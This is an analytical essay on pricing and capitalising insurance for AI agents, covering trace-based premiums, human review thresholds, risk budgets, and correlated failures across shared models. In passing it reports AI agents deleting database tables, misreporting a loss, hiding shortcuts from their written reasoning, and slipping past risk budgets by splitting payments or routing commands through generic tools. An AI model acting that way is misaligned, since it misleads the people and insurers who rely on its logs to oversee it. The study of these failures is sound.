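Xu and colleagues propose a more detailed method for pricing an agent's insurance from its traces, the logs of what it did in each run. Their unit is the episode, which combines one customer, one task and one trace with the assets at risk. They think an insurer shouldn't charge one price per AI model, because the same model can be harmless in a test environment and catastrophic in a financial workflow.

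Fixed rules, with no language model acting as judge, sort each action into a class such as reading, writing, deleting or paying. They then score it on five features: how hard it is to reverse (α), how much it could affect (β), how uncertain the agent is (γ), where it comes in the run (δ), and how clearly the log would show that the agent caused a loss (ε). The action's score is

r = α × (w₁ × s(β) + w₂ × γ + w₃ × δ + w₄ × ε)

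The weights w depend on the type of work, and s converts β to a number between 0 and 1. α multiplies everything else, so an action that changes nothing, such as reading a file, scores zero.

In their worked example, a coding agent repairs the way a program reads dates and then runs a migration, which rewrites records in a live database. Most of its ten actions only read or test something and score zero. Editing the program scores 0.08. The migration scores

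0.90 × (0.35 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.90) = 0.62

The risk score of the whole run, R, is 0.6 times the average action score plus 0.4 times the average of the worst scores, so that many safe actions can't average out a dangerous one. Here R is 0.29, which the formula 1/(1 + e^(3 − 6R)) converts to a 22 percent chance of failure. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. The premium is the expected loss plus 5 percent, a $50 fee and 0.3 times the CVaR95, for a total of $12,324.

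The tail figure in this example, $18,327, is too low. If 22 percent of runs fail and a failure costs $29,200 on average, the worst 5 percent of runs must lose at least $29,200 on average.

The example's estimate of the chance of failure may be too high. Elsewhere the paper averages the worst fifth of the actions, which would be two out of ten here, but the example counts only the migration. Including the edit lowers the estimate to about 13 percent. The example's alarm stops the agent before a hard-to-reverse action if the estimate exceeds 15 percent, so the migration would go ahead with the lower estimate.

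The formula also needs new settings for each kind of work. With the default settings, it gives a run that scores zero a 4.7 percent chance of failure, more than 200 times the invoice agent's class rate. An insurer could fit the formula to invoice agents, but at 2 losses per 10,000 payments it would need about 50,000 payments to observe ten losses. The method therefore still depends on scarce loss data, though only to set two numbers.

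### When is a reviewer worth the cost?

A reviewer can prevent a loss that insurance would only transfer to the insurer. Xu and colleagues derive a rule for choosing between the two, under which an action should be reviewed if the review reduces expected claims by at least the extra cost of reviewing.

The invoice clerk prevents 60 percent of losses averaging $50,000 and costs $4 per payment. If p is the chance that a payment causes a loss, review is worthwhile when

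0.6 × $50,000 × p ≥ $4

This gives a threshold of 1.33 losses per 10,000 payments. At the class rate of 2 per 10,000, the clerk prevents an average of $6 in losses per payment, so the company should keep the clerk.

With a K of 50,000, the insurer's estimate reaches 1.33 after 25,000 unsupervised payments without a loss, which takes two and a half years. If the clerk stays, it takes 62,500 loss-free payments. Even an agent with a true rate of 1 per 10,000 has only an 8 percent chance of making 25,000 unsupervised payments without a loss. The test with 500 forgeries could replace this record if the insurer gave it at least 40 percent of the weight it gives live experience.

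The earlier threshold for dismissing the clerk was 1.03 because the calculation included the insurer's 30 percent loading, which the clerk saves the company along with the loss itself. A charge for tail risk also makes each avoided loss more valuable, so the agent needs a better record before the company can dismiss the clerk.

| What the company saves by avoiding a loss | Review pays above this loss rate (per 10,000) | Clean payments needed |
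|---|---|---|
| Expected loss only | 1.33 | 25,000 |
| Expected loss and 30% loading | 1.03 | 47,500 |
| Expected loss and tail charge on the year's total | 1.20 | about 33,000 |
| Expected loss and tail charge on each payment | 0.67 | 100,000 |

Both tail charges are 5 percent of the CVaR95, the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases, but one is calculated on a year of payments and the other on a single payment. For a year at the class rate, the CVaR95 is about $272,000, so the charge is about $13,600. For a single payment, it is $200, so the charge is $10, or $100,000 over 10,000 payments. The yearly charge is smaller because good and bad payments partly cancel out over a year. It is right if payments fail independently, and the larger charge would be right if they all failed together.

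The rule counts claims, which can be much smaller than the company's losses. With a $25,000 deductible, each $50,000 loss costs the insurer only $25,000, so the threshold doubles to 2.67. An average agent would then pass the insurer's test even though the clerk still saves the company money.

Poor logs have the same effect, because Xu and colleagues reduce the expected claim when the log wouldn't clearly show that the agent caused the loss. If the company could prove only half of its losses, the threshold would again be 2.67. An agent whose mistakes are hard to trace would therefore seem to need less review.

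The rule is more useful for deciding which payments to review than for deciding whether to keep the clerk. Suppose 10 percent of payments go to suppliers who recently changed their bank details, and these cause 80 percent of the losses. Reviewing only those 1,000 payments costs $4,000 a year and avoids $48,000 of losses, for a net gain of $44,000. Reviewing the other 9,000 as well would cost another $36,000 and avoid only $12,000 more, reducing the net gain to $20,000. The company would therefore let nine in ten payments go unsupervised, even though the agent's overall loss rate was still well above the threshold.

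### What if the clerk misses most errors?

At the class rate, reviewing every payment is worth the cost only if the clerk catches at least 40 percent of losses. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, and only about 5 percent late in long sessions. A clerk who caught 13.6 percent of losses would be worth the cost only if there were more than 5.9 losses per 10,000 payments. At a 5 percent catch rate, there would have to be more than 16.

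The worse the reviewer, the more dangerous an agent can be and still pass the rule. Under the rule, a company with a clerk who catches 13.6 percent should stop reviewing an agent that causes 5 losses per 10,000 payments, two and a half times the class rate. Removing this clerk would save money, but the agent might be too dangerous to use at all. To decide whether to use it, the company would have to compare the agent's benefits with its losses, or with doing the work some other way.

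A reviewer who misses most failures can still be worth paying for when the actions are the riskiest ones. In the database example, Xu and colleagues assume that a review costs $80. A reviewer who caught 13.6 percent of failures would avoid about $880 of the $6,453 expected loss. For the payments to changed bank details, a clerk who caught only 5 percent would break even.

The clerk might pay more attention to 1,000 selected payments than to all 10,000. But only one in 625 of the selected payments would cause a loss, so on most days the clerk would still see only good invoices. The company could measure the clerk's attention by adding forged test invoices to the queue. An insurer could reasonably ask for the result, since the 60 percent matters as much to the calculation as the agent's loss rate.

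### How well did the method work?

Xu and colleagues first tested the pricing on five batches of 5,000 simulated episodes. A single price for all customers differed from the true expected loss by $17,700 on average. Pricing from the full episode reduced the error to $569.

The improvement partly reflects the simulation's design. Each episode had a hidden chance of failure, and its actions' risk features were that chance plus a little noise. The resulting risk estimates ranked the episodes almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.948. The experiment shows that the method can recover information when the traces contain it, but real traces may contain much less.

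Real traces were much less informative. On 5,000 runs by coding agents, the method predicted which tasks would fail with an AUC of 0.637. AUC is the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, so guessing would give 0.5. A neural network trained on the sequences of tool calls reached 0.676. Xu and colleagues prefer their own score because customers and claims staff can inspect it, which is reasonable given the small difference in AUC.

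However, R alone had an AUC of only 0.548. The formula that converts R into a chance of failure keeps the runs in the same order, so it can't raise the AUC, and the 0.637 must depend on information that the published formula doesn't use. Failing a coding task also differs from causing an insured loss, since a failed repair in a test environment may cost nobody anything.

They tested the review rule on 1,000 real coding traces, to which they attached invented customers with different assets. Reviewing the episodes that the rule selected reduced the CVaR95 by 72 percent, to about $3,100:

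| Who or what selects episodes for review | Share reviewed | CVaR95 after review |
|---|---|---|
| Expected savings exceed the review cost | 18.8% | about $3,100 |
| Any delete, database or financial action | 25.7% | about $5,000 |
| A panel of AI reviewers | 51.3% | about $3,100 |

The first row is good evidence that review can be much more selective if the loss model is right, since the rule matched the AI panel with little more than a third as many reviews. It doesn't show that a person could safely ignore the other 81 percent of episodes. The same loss model chose which episodes to review and then calculated how much money the reviews saved. The AI panel was at a disadvantage because it wasn't given those dollar figures. No human reviewed anything in this comparison, and Xu and colleagues assumed how much loss a review prevents.

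An expert also checked 300 episodes and accepted the suggested labels for 295, though seeing the suggestions first makes agreement more likely. The expert gave the explanation of the loss a full "yes" in only 53.7 percent of cases and a "partial" in the rest. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the check supports the labels but not the size of the losses.

The loss sizes come from scenarios, not insurance claims. The researchers compared them with 31 public cases, ranging from an $812 dispute over an Air Canada chatbot to a cyberattack on Change Healthcare projected to cost $2.3 billion. Their scenario for financial work has a 15 percent chance of a claim averaging $501,000, which gives an expected loss of about $75,000 per episode. The invoice agent's expected loss is $10 per payment. An insurer could use such scenarios to compare policies under stress, but not to set a premium or a threshold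 for dismissing a clerk.

### Why a defined role matters

Xu and colleagues also prove a theorem about how many episodes an insurer needs before pricing from traces beats a single price per product. The number grows in proportion to

B⁴ × F⁴ × d / Δ²

B is the largest possible claim, F limits the size of the features, d is the number of features, and Δ is the reduction in squared pricing error from knowing the customer and the trace. Doubling B multiplies the number by 16 if traces become no more informative.

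A defined role limits d, which can't exceed the number of feature types times the maximum number of steps. An invoice agent with 20 feature types and at most 10 steps has a d of up to 200. A general-purpose agent with 200 feature types and at most 500 steps could have a d of 100,000 and would then need 500 times as many episodes, all else equal. If there is no limit on an agent's tools or steps, the theorem gives no finite number of episodes.

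This does not prove that general-purpose agents are uninsurable. The theorem gives a sufficient number of episodes, but fewer might be enough. An insurer could also compress a long trace into a few features. Xu and colleagues accept that prediction may be possible in principle, and they base their case partly on what the contract requires. The customer has to know which activities the premium covers, and a claims adjuster has to be able to check why the insurer priced a trace as it did.

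The theorem assumes that episodes are independent and come from a process that doesn't change. But episodes may not be independent when agents share an AI model, and updating the model changes the process. The theorem also has an unspecified constant, so insurers can't use it to calculate how many payments they need.

### Paying for each action from a risk budget

A company could also leave an agent unsupervised until it has used up a fixed amount of risk. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes putting a price on each action before it happens. The contract names a safer alternative in advance, and for paying an invoice it is to draft the payment for approval. The price, or toll, is the difference in risk between the two:

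toll = risk if the agent acts − risk if it takes the safer alternative

The agent starts with a budget, and the software cautiously estimates how much of it each action would use. If enough is left, the action goes ahead and the budget shrinks. Otherwise, the software takes the safer alternative, blocks the action, or sends it to a person.

Suppose an ordinary payment has a toll of $25, a payment to changed bank details has a toll of $600, and the daily budget is $1,700. Thirty-eight ordinary payments and one payment to changed bank details use $1,550. A second payment to changed bank details would exceed the budget, so it goes to the clerk.

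Chen proves that the tolls of all executed actions stay within the budget if the cautious estimates are right. This limits the total risk under the chosen measure, but an agent can still lose $50,000 on a payment with a $25 toll.

A companion paper, *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026), aims for a stronger guarantee by setting reserves that cover the actual losses with, for example, 95 percent probability. This method works poorly for rare losses of a fixed size. With the invoice agent's class rate and Chen's equal allowance for error on each action, a batch of up to 250 payments needs no reserve, because the chance of any loss is below 5 percent. A batch of 10,000 needs a reserve of $50,000 for every payment, or $500 million in total. No company would pay for that, so an insurer would have to accept a weaker guarantee.

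In an experiment with a simulated refund service, unrestricted agents lost $302 on average. With a budget of 400 units, the software let through 63 percent of the agent's authority (a weighted share of its actions), and the average loss fell to $52. In a database task, there was no loss with budgets up to about 5,500. A budget of 6,500 was large enough for agents to delete a table, and the average loss rose to $947, nearly as much as without any control. The budget limited how much damage agents could do, but it couldn't distinguish a sensible deletion from a mistaken one.

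Chen also ran three models live on two database tasks, with five repetitions each. With a low budget, none of the 30 runs caused a loss. With a high budget, both GPT models deleted the table in all five repetitions, and DeepSeek-V3.1 deleted it in two. An insurer that had tested DeepSeek only once might easily have concluded that it wouldn't delete the table.

The results also changed with the task. After a refusal, GPT-5.4-mini made the most further attempts at risky actions on one task and the fewest on the other. So an insurer can't assume an agent that behaves well in a test will behave well in a different job, even in the same kind of database.

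Splitting an action into smaller ones can get around a budget. In an early version of Chen's system, a $500 refund needed a reserve of 675 and exceeded the budget, but ten $50 coupons needed no reserve and went through. Chen fixed this by adding up payments to the same customer over a period of time. An invoice agent would need a similar rule for instalments, and it would have to recognise when two supplier names belong to the same company.

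None of these experiments measured what happens after an action reaches a person. Sending payments to the clerk when the budget runs out adds little protection if the clerk approves almost everything.

### When an underwriter's signature replaces a person's

The payment standard proposed in *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to letting an insurer authorise unsupervised action. An agent that needs a user's money before it can do a job, such as exchanging currency, can ask an underwriter to cover any loss. The underwriter sets a premium and may require the agent's provider to deposit collateral. If the user has a software assistant, the money is released when the assistant and either the user or the underwriter approve. The underwriter can then approve the transfer in the user's place, though the user must still agree to the premium.

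If the underwriter refuses, the user can override the decision and bear the whole risk. This leaves a person responsible for the cases the underwriter considers most dangerous. That division of work is sensible if the underwriter can tell which cases are the most dangerous.

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15 percent. With accurate risk estimates and no loading on the premium, users bought cover for 45 percent of jobs and their losses fell by 61 percent. With a loading of 100 percent, they bought cover for 13 percent and their losses fell by 24 percent.

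The underwriter lost $1,412 without a loading, and the paper takes this as evidence that a loading is necessary. Real insurers do need one because they have costs to pay, but the underwriter in this simulation should break even on average without it, so one small loss could be bad luck.

In the most worrying result, an underwriter failed to recognise any risky job. Premiums fell, the share of insured jobs rose from 45 to 82 percent, and the underwriter lost more than $67,000. Users were well protected as long as the underwriter could pay. Under the proposed standard, its signature would also have released money for many more jobs without a person's approval. Low premiums and an underwriter's willingness to insure can therefore mean that nobody has noticed the risk. Hua and colleagues call risk modelling the bottleneck of their scheme, and their simulation supplies the failure rates that a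 real underwriter would have to discover.

### What a log can leave out

All of these methods need accurate records of what the agent did, and the agent's own account isn't enough. An insurer that relied on the Replit agent's false message to Lemkin would have treated a temporary loss as permanent.

Training can make such accounts less reliable. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run that accidentally penalized shortcuts in a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. An insurer that read only the reasoning would have thought the model had improved.

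Xu and colleagues avoid part of this problem by scoring tool calls, which the surrounding software can record whether or not the agent mentions them. A log of tool calls can show that the invoice agent opened a purchase order before paying, but not whether it compared the amounts. They also couldn't compute their measure of the agent's uncertainty for the coding traces, because it requires several attempts at the same step and each trace recorded only one.

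Discounts for clean logs could make the logs less reliable. If a company pays a lower premium when its agent's log has fewer risky actions, it has a reason to adjust the agent until the log looks better. The agent might become safer, or it might do the same things through tools that are scored as harmless. In one of Chen's tests, a command to delete a table received less than a quarter of the proper reserve when the agent sent it through a general-purpose database tool. Chen corrected this by reading the command itself, but only for the database commands in the test.

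An insurer can compare the agent's log with records that the agent can't change, such as the bank's statements and the suppliers' accounts. It can also require random checks of payments that nobody would otherwise review. If the agent has started paying 5 percent of invoices without a matching purchase order, a clerk who checks 500 random payments for $2,000 will find about 25 of them. Random checks are much less likely to find rare losses. If two of the year's 10,000 payments went to forgers, the same 500 checks would have only about a 10 percent chance of including at least one of them.

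## What happens to the signal when many agents can fail at once?

Random checks can catch one agent's mistakes. An insurer that covers a thousand invoice agents also needs to know whether they could all go wrong in the same week, because many may run on the same AI model. If they could, a low premium and a clean record are much weaker evidence that any one of them is safe to run without a clerk supervising it.

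### Why pooling works when agents fail separately

At the class rate, an agent that makes 10,000 payments a year causes an average of two losses a year, each of $50,000, but in some years it causes none and in others five. An insurer that charges a $130,000 annual premium to cover a single agent has about a one in three chance of paying out more than it collects.

With more agents, good and bad luck cancel out. If the agents fail independently, the standard deviation of the average loss per agent shrinks with the square root of their number:

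| Agents insured | Standard deviation of the average loss | Chance that claims exceed premiums |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $70,700 | 32% |
| 10 | $22,400 | 8% |
| 100 | $7,100 | about 1 in 50,000 |
| 1,000 | $2,200 | practically zero |

With a thousand agents, the insurer can be almost certain that the average loss will be close to $100,000. It needs little capital beyond the premiums, so competition can push the price down towards the expected loss. The price is then informative, because an agent with half the loss rate should cost about half as much to insure.

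### What a shared cause does to the average

Xu and colleagues prove that pooling stops helping when all customers share a cause of loss. Let q be the chance of a shared shock in a given year. The average loss per customer is μ₀ in an ordinary year and μ₁ in a shock year.

The variance of the average loss has two parts. One comes from luck within each kind of year, and it shrinks towards zero as customers join, just as in the table. The other comes from not knowing which kind of year it will be. The long-run average is q(μ₁ − μ₀) above the ordinary mean and (1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀) below the shock mean, so this second part is

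(1 − q) × q²(μ₁ − μ₀)² + q × (1 − q)²(μ₁ − μ₀)² = q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)²

The number of customers doesn't appear in it.

Suppose 1,000 companies run invoice agents on the same model, each with an expected loss of $100,000 in an ordinary year. Each year there is a 1 percent chance that a fault in the model raises the average loss to $5 million, or 100 misdirected payments per company. Each company's expected annual loss is therefore $149,000. The standard deviation is about $495,000 for one company and $488,000 for the average of all 1,000, and it would still be about $488,000 with a million companies.

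Xu and colleagues also show that an insurer with a large pool runs out of money with a probability of at least q a year if its assets per customer are below μ₁. The insurer in this example therefore needs about $5 billion. With a 30 percent loading, it collects $194,000 a year from each customer, so a single shock would use up about 26 years of premiums. If investors want 5 percent a year for supplying the rest of the $5 billion, each customer's premium rises by $240,000, to about $434,000.

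Solvency rules may not require the insurer to hold $5 billion. According to Trout and colleagues, these rules typically require enough capital to cover a loss that happens once in 200 years. The insurer would have to hold capital for a shock with a 1 in 100 annual chance, but could hold almost none for one with a 1 in 300 chance. The requirement therefore depends on the estimated probability of an event that nobody has observed.

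### Ten good years

The 1,000 companies have a 90 percent chance of getting through ten years without a shock. In that time, their agents would make 100 million payments and cause about 20,000 ordinary losses, so the insurer would know the ordinary loss rate to within about 1.5 percent. But it would have only ten yearly observations of whether a shock occurs, so even if none did, the 95 percent upper bound on the annual probability of a shock would still be 26 percent.

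Before the cost of capital, an insurer would charge about $143,000 if it put the chance of a shock at 0.2 percent a year, and $321,000 if it put the chance at 3 percent. The chance of ten years without a shock is 98 percent under the lower estimate and 74 percent under the higher one, so such a record would barely help an insurer choose between them.

An insurer that ignores the shock looks like the better business. Suppose it charges $130,000 and holds $200 million of capital. It earns $30 million in an average year before its other costs, and it undercuts any competitor that charges for the shock. If the shock comes, it has at most $330 million to pay $5 billion of claims, or about 7 cents on the dollar. Its owners lose $200 million, and its customers are left with more than $4.6 billion in unpaid claims. Having its own money at stake therefore gives an insurer much less reason to judge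 the risk of shared failures carefully than the risk of ordinary ones.

### Would a clerk catch a shared failure?

Many AI agents may run on the same model and fail together, but human reviewers don't share a model, so human review may be more valuable against a shared failure than records of ordinary losses suggest.

A 1 percent chance of 100 losses adds one expected loss a year. If the clerk catches 60 percent of those losses as well, that saves $39,000 a year, including the 30 percent loading. This almost covers the clerk's $40,000 cost, even if the agent never causes an ordinary loss. Dismissing the clerk would save money only if the agent caused less than about one ordinary loss every 39 years. The clerk also reduces the capital the insurer needs, which is worth about another $150,000 a year at 5 percent. Once the insurer charges for that capital, keeping the clerk saves money even if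 the agent never causes an ordinary loss.

A clerk might do worse than this during a shared attack, because the forgeries could be unusually good. At the 13.6 percent catch rate from Anthropic's experiment, the total saving would be about $42,000, just enough to cover the clerk's cost. But a hundred bad payments in a few weeks may be easier to notice than two in a year.

This calculation depends on an invented shock. If its annual chance were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the clerk would save only $3,900 a year in expected shock losses and loading. The capital saving would still be about $150,000 if the insurer held enough capital to pay for the shock, but an insurer following a 1-in-200-year standard might hold almost no capital for it.

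### How could a thousand agents fail together?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind over 80 percent of deployments, according to a figure that Trout and colleagues take from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. The share for agents may differ, and Trout and colleagues write that nobody systematically tracks it.

An insurer can spread its customers across providers, but this helps only a little when there are so few providers. If the 1,000 companies were split equally among three providers with independent 1 percent shocks, the standard deviation would fall from $488,000 to about $281,000. The chance of at least one shock would rise to 3 percent a year, though each shock would hit only a third of the customers.

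Trout and colleagues think the danger from any single provider is reduced because each provider maintains several families of models that fail in different ways, and because most developers keep a backup with another provider. Backups are useful in an outage, but they help much less when the model keeps running and makes bad decisions, since nobody knows to switch. Trout and colleagues also warn that agents often fail silently and produce plausible but wrong output. Even when a developer does switch, the agent then runs on a model the insurer may never have tested.

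A faulty update could hit every customer at once. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later after many users found it sycophantic. An invoice agent with a similar fault might accept a forger's explanation for a changed bank account.

The best-known bad update to ordinary software came in July 2024, when one from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Trout and colleagues cite estimates of tens of billions of dollars in US losses. Delta Air Lines put its loss at $500 million, a disputed figure that Xu and colleagues use as a benchmark for severe losses. The crashes were obvious, so companies could start repairs the same day, whereas a faulty invoice agent might pay the wrong accounts for weeks before a supplier complained.

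Attackers can create a shared failure without any update. A forger who finds an invoice layout that fools one agent can send it to every company that uses the same model. Researchers have also demonstrated hidden instructions that spread from agent to agent, and attacks that get past the safeguards of many different models. Trout and colleagues report that attacks of this kind have so far only been demonstrated and have caused no major loss. They also point out that developers replace much of the technology every few months, so losses from a hidden weakness have less time to build up than losses from asbestos did. But each update also weakens the agent's loss record as evidence.

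Agents might also fail together because they react to each other. Suppose suppliers' billing agents raise prices slightly whenever customers pay without complaint, and customers' agents accept any invoice within 3 percent of the last one. Prices at thousands of companies could then climb 3 percent a month, or about 43 percent in a year, even though every agent follows its instructions. An insurer that tested each agent separately would find nothing wrong.

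Trout and colleagues describe an experiment in which two agents each recognized the same scam, but then agreed with each other instead of checking. They estimate that at most fifty people worldwide study failures among interacting agents full-time.

Finally, a court ruling can change the cost of many claims in one day. Trout and colleagues partly blame unexpected changes in legal doctrine for the crisis that nearly brought down American liability insurance in the 1980s. Using several model providers would not protect an insurer against such changes.

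### Can insurers model a shock they haven't seen?

Insurers of hurricanes and earthquakes face the same shortage of past events, so they use catastrophe models. A modeller invents many possible events, estimates how likely each one is, and works out which policyholders would suffer losses. Cyber insurers have used such scenarios for years to estimate the cost of an outage at a large cloud company, so the claim by Leung and colleagues that dependence on a few model providers is a new insurance problem seems somewhat overstated.

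Outages are probably easier to model than silent faults. For an outage, the insurer needs to know who uses the provider, how long the outage lasts and how much each company loses per hour. For a silent fault, it would also have to estimate how often agents make bad decisions, how long those decisions go unnoticed and whether the money can be recovered.

Trout and colleagues wrote in 2026 that much of the modelling that AI insurance needs did not yet exist. They want scenarios that define the event precisely, estimate the 1-in-100-year or 1-in-250-year loss, and describe how the loss spreads and how much capital it uses up. They also want insurers to map which agents share models, cloud services, tools and data sources.

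A map of dependencies would help insurers estimate the size of a shock more than its probability. Earthquake modellers can estimate probabilities by studying faults and centuries of past earthquakes, but AI models change every few months. An insurer could still use the map to test whether its capital would cover a particular failure, without knowing how likely that failure is.

### What happens when insurers charge for the worst cases?

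Even losses without a shared cause can be hard to insure if a few of them are enormous. In 2012, a faulty software deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. The error was confined to one company, but a small insurer that covered the loss in full would have gone bankrupt.

Xu and colleagues' scenario for financial agents has such a heavy tail. The median claim is about $163,000, but the average is $501,000, and one claim in a thousand exceeds about $17 million. Pooling still works if these losses are independent, but the insurer needs about nine and a half times as many claims for its total to be as predictable as if all claims were the same size.

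Xu and colleagues simulated insurers under different premium formulas. They counted an outcome as solvent if one period's premiums covered claims and administrative costs without outside capital or reinsurance. With a heavy charge for tail risk (a λ of 1 on the CVaR95), 79.8 percent of outcomes were solvent, compared with 4.5 percent under a rival formula without this charge. With a lighter charge (a λ of 0.3), the figures were 23.8 and 1.7 percent.

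The comparison makes the tail charge look better than it should, because the rival formula sometimes charges less than the expected loss. In Xu and colleagues' database migration example, it sets a premium of about $3,700 against an expected loss of $6,453. No insurer could survive for long on such prices, regardless of how likely extreme losses are. Even with the heavy charge, premiums fell short in one outcome in five, so the insurer would still need capital.

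Higher prices also drove customers away. At the lighter charge, 14.8 percent of customers bought cover, compared with 31.1 percent under the rival formula and 57.4 percent when that formula used risk estimates from the agents' action logs. The most popular insurance left its insurer insolvent in nearly every outcome. In a real market, outsiders might have taken its low price and wide use as evidence that the agents were safe.

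When Xu and colleagues varied the chance of a systemic event between 0 and 5 percent in their simulation, that chance mattered much less for insolvency than whether the formula set premiums high enough. The simulation therefore isn't evidence that shared shocks cause most insolvencies. Their proof about shared shocks still holds, but a shock's importance depends on its size as well as its probability.

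Reviewing risky actions can make some agents insurable again. In simulated data with the heavy tail charge, cover was worth buying for 51.5 percent of episodes without controls and 67.5 percent with the best choice of controls. On real coding logs, the share rose only from 83.6 to 83.9 percent, so the benefit seems to depend heavily on the kind of work.

### Limits and exclusions take the shock out of the price

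Insurers don't have to charge for a shock if their policies don't pay for most of it. According to Trout and colleagues, AI insurers currently rely on limits in the tens of millions of dollars and on exclusions, for example for a large outage at a model provider. For the 1,000 invoice companies, different terms would have these effects:

| Terms | Insurer pays in a shock year | Customers bear | Premium before capital costs |
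|---|---|---|---|
| Full cover | $5 billion | nothing | $194,000 |
| $1 million limit per company | $1 billion | $4 billion | $142,000 |
| $250,000 limit per company | $250 million | $4.75 billion | $131,000 |
| Shared failures excluded | $100 million | $4.9 billion | $130,000 |

With the $250,000 limit, the premium is almost the same as if the shock didn't exist. Two agents with the same ordinary loss rate would get nearly identical quotes, even if one ran on a fragile model and the other on a robust one. The quote would still appear to justify dismissing the clerk at about the same loss rate as before, even though the company would bear an average of $4.75 million itself in a shock year.

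When a policy excludes shared failures, the insurer has no financial reason to assess the model provider and may not have done so. A company that shows such a policy to a supplier is offering evidence about the agent's ordinary mistakes, but none about a fault in the model.

Trout and colleagues nevertheless recommend excluding failures of upstream model providers for now, because insurers can't yet price them. This is sensible because it helps insurers survive, and stating the exclusion explicitly is at least more honest than selling a policy the insurer couldn't honour. Leung and colleagues studied 26 items and found no public product among them that covers losses accumulating across many policyholders. They quote Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who told the Financial Times that insurers can absorb a very large loss at one company but can't readily price "a systemic, correlated,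 aggregated risk".

It may be hard to tell which losses the exclusion applies to. If an invoice agent pays a forger, the cause could be the model, the company's instructions or a missing check on bank details. Trout and colleagues warn that claims staff can't enforce such an exclusion without logs that let them trace the error. A company with poor logs could face a long dispute while thousands of others are making the same claim.

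A company could learn more by asking for one quote with the exclusion and one without it. The difference would show what the insurer charges to cover the shared failure, including the cost of capital. If the insurer won't remove the exclusion at any price, the company still won't know how likely the failure is and will have to judge that risk itself.

### Who could pay for a very large failure?

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than $50 billion and virtually none for larger ones. They think losses in the low tens of billions would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity. The CrowdStrike outage falls in that range. They place the September 11 attacks (about $150 billion in today's money) and the COVID-19 pandemic (about $20 trillion) above the $50 billion threshold.

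The $50 billion figure is presented as a rule of thumb, without a supporting calculation. It refers to total losses, but whether insurers can pay depends on insured losses. By estimates cited in the same source, insurance covers only 1 to 10 percent of cyber losses, so a $50 billion failure with similar cover would lead to claims of $0.5 billion to $5 billion. If companies bought full cover so that their agents could work alone, claims would come much closer to $50 billion, while cyber insurers worldwide collect only about $16 billion a year in premiums.

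Losses from a shared failure can exceed $50 billion without ruining any single company. Xu and colleagues consider a model failure that costs each customer $50,000 and has a 1 percent chance of happening. For an agent with ten million customers, they put the added expected cost at $5 billion, but the failure would cost $500 billion if it happened.

Reinsurance is the usual way to spread such a loss further. A reinsurer may be able to pool AI failures with hurricanes and earthquakes, which have different causes, even though the original insurer can't pool its AI customers with each other. This pooling is the best reason to think shared AI failures are insurable up to a point. Reinsurance works less well for the largest failures, because they could also damage the reinsurer's investments. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that AI-related companies have produced about three-quarters of the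 S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT launched.

A reinsurer could also improve the signal by asking its client insurers which models they depend on. It could then learn how many of them share a model, which no single insurer can see. It would miss this if it received only total premiums and claims.

Catastrophe bonds bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors deposit money and receive interest, but they lose some or all of the deposit if a defined catastrophe happens. Because the money is deposited in advance, the bond can pay even if many insurers fail. Trout and colleagues report that these bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover, partly because setting aside the full amount is expensive.

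A bond's price depends directly on the chance of a shared failure, so it could reveal a risk that ordinary policies hide. If investors demanded twice as much extra interest for a bond on one model provider as for an identical bond on another, companies would have a reason to ask why. A single bond's price would be harder to interpret, since investors also charge for uncertainty. Trout and colleagues doubt that investors know enough about AI companies to price the risk well without costly assessments.

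The model developers could also insure each other through a mutual, as shipowners do. Trout and colleagues favour this option, partly because nuclear power companies' mutuals have inspected and disciplined their members. AI developers understand the technology better than most insurers do, and each would have to help pay for the others' failures. If its competitors decided to charge one developer more, that could be a very informative signal. But three dominant members can't spread risk very widely, and a weakness common to all their models would hit every member. The developers might also be reluctant to show competitors their safety problems.

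Only a government could pay for losses above some level. Trout and colleagues propose layers of coverage in which private insurers pay first, the industry next and the government last. Private insurers would then have little reason to assess losses in the government's layer, so the price of their policies wouldn't reflect the risk of the worst cases. However, the government could set conditions, such as security requirements, in return for its promise to pay. It could also give insurers summary results from classified tests of AI models, which they couldn't get elsewhere.

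Governments may support insurance mainly to encourage companies to use AI. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes American policies to build a robust AI insurance market that would speed up adoption. That may be a good economic aim, but government support would make an offer of insurance weaker evidence of safety, as with terrorism cover after 2001.

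### Making a shared failure smaller

The formula for a shared shock also suggests that reducing the extra loss in a shock year is a better remedy than adding customers. The standard deviation is proportional to that loss, so halving the loss halves the standard deviation.

A daily bank cap of $500,000 with an evening check would limit the extra loss from a shock to $500,000 per company. In the example, this reduces the standard deviation from $488,000 to about $50,000 and the cost of a shock year from $5 billion to $600 million. But if the payments look normal until suppliers complain, the cap only slows the losses.

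Companies could also install updates at different times. If 50 of the 1,000 companies update first and the others see the fault before they update, the average loss in a shock year is about $345,000 instead of $5 million. An insurer could require staggered updates as a condition of cover, as long as the model provider lets customers choose when to change versions. Staggering wouldn't help against an attack that works on the existing version.

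Trout and colleagues propose similar protections for whole networks of agents. Firewalls could stop malicious instructions from spreading between companies, and circuit breakers could slow or isolate groups of agents that start behaving abnormally, much as stock exchanges halt trading. A circuit breaker can cause losses if it stops thousands of legitimate payments, so someone would have to decide in advance when it should trigger and who can switch the agents back on.

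## What do insurers cover and exclude today?

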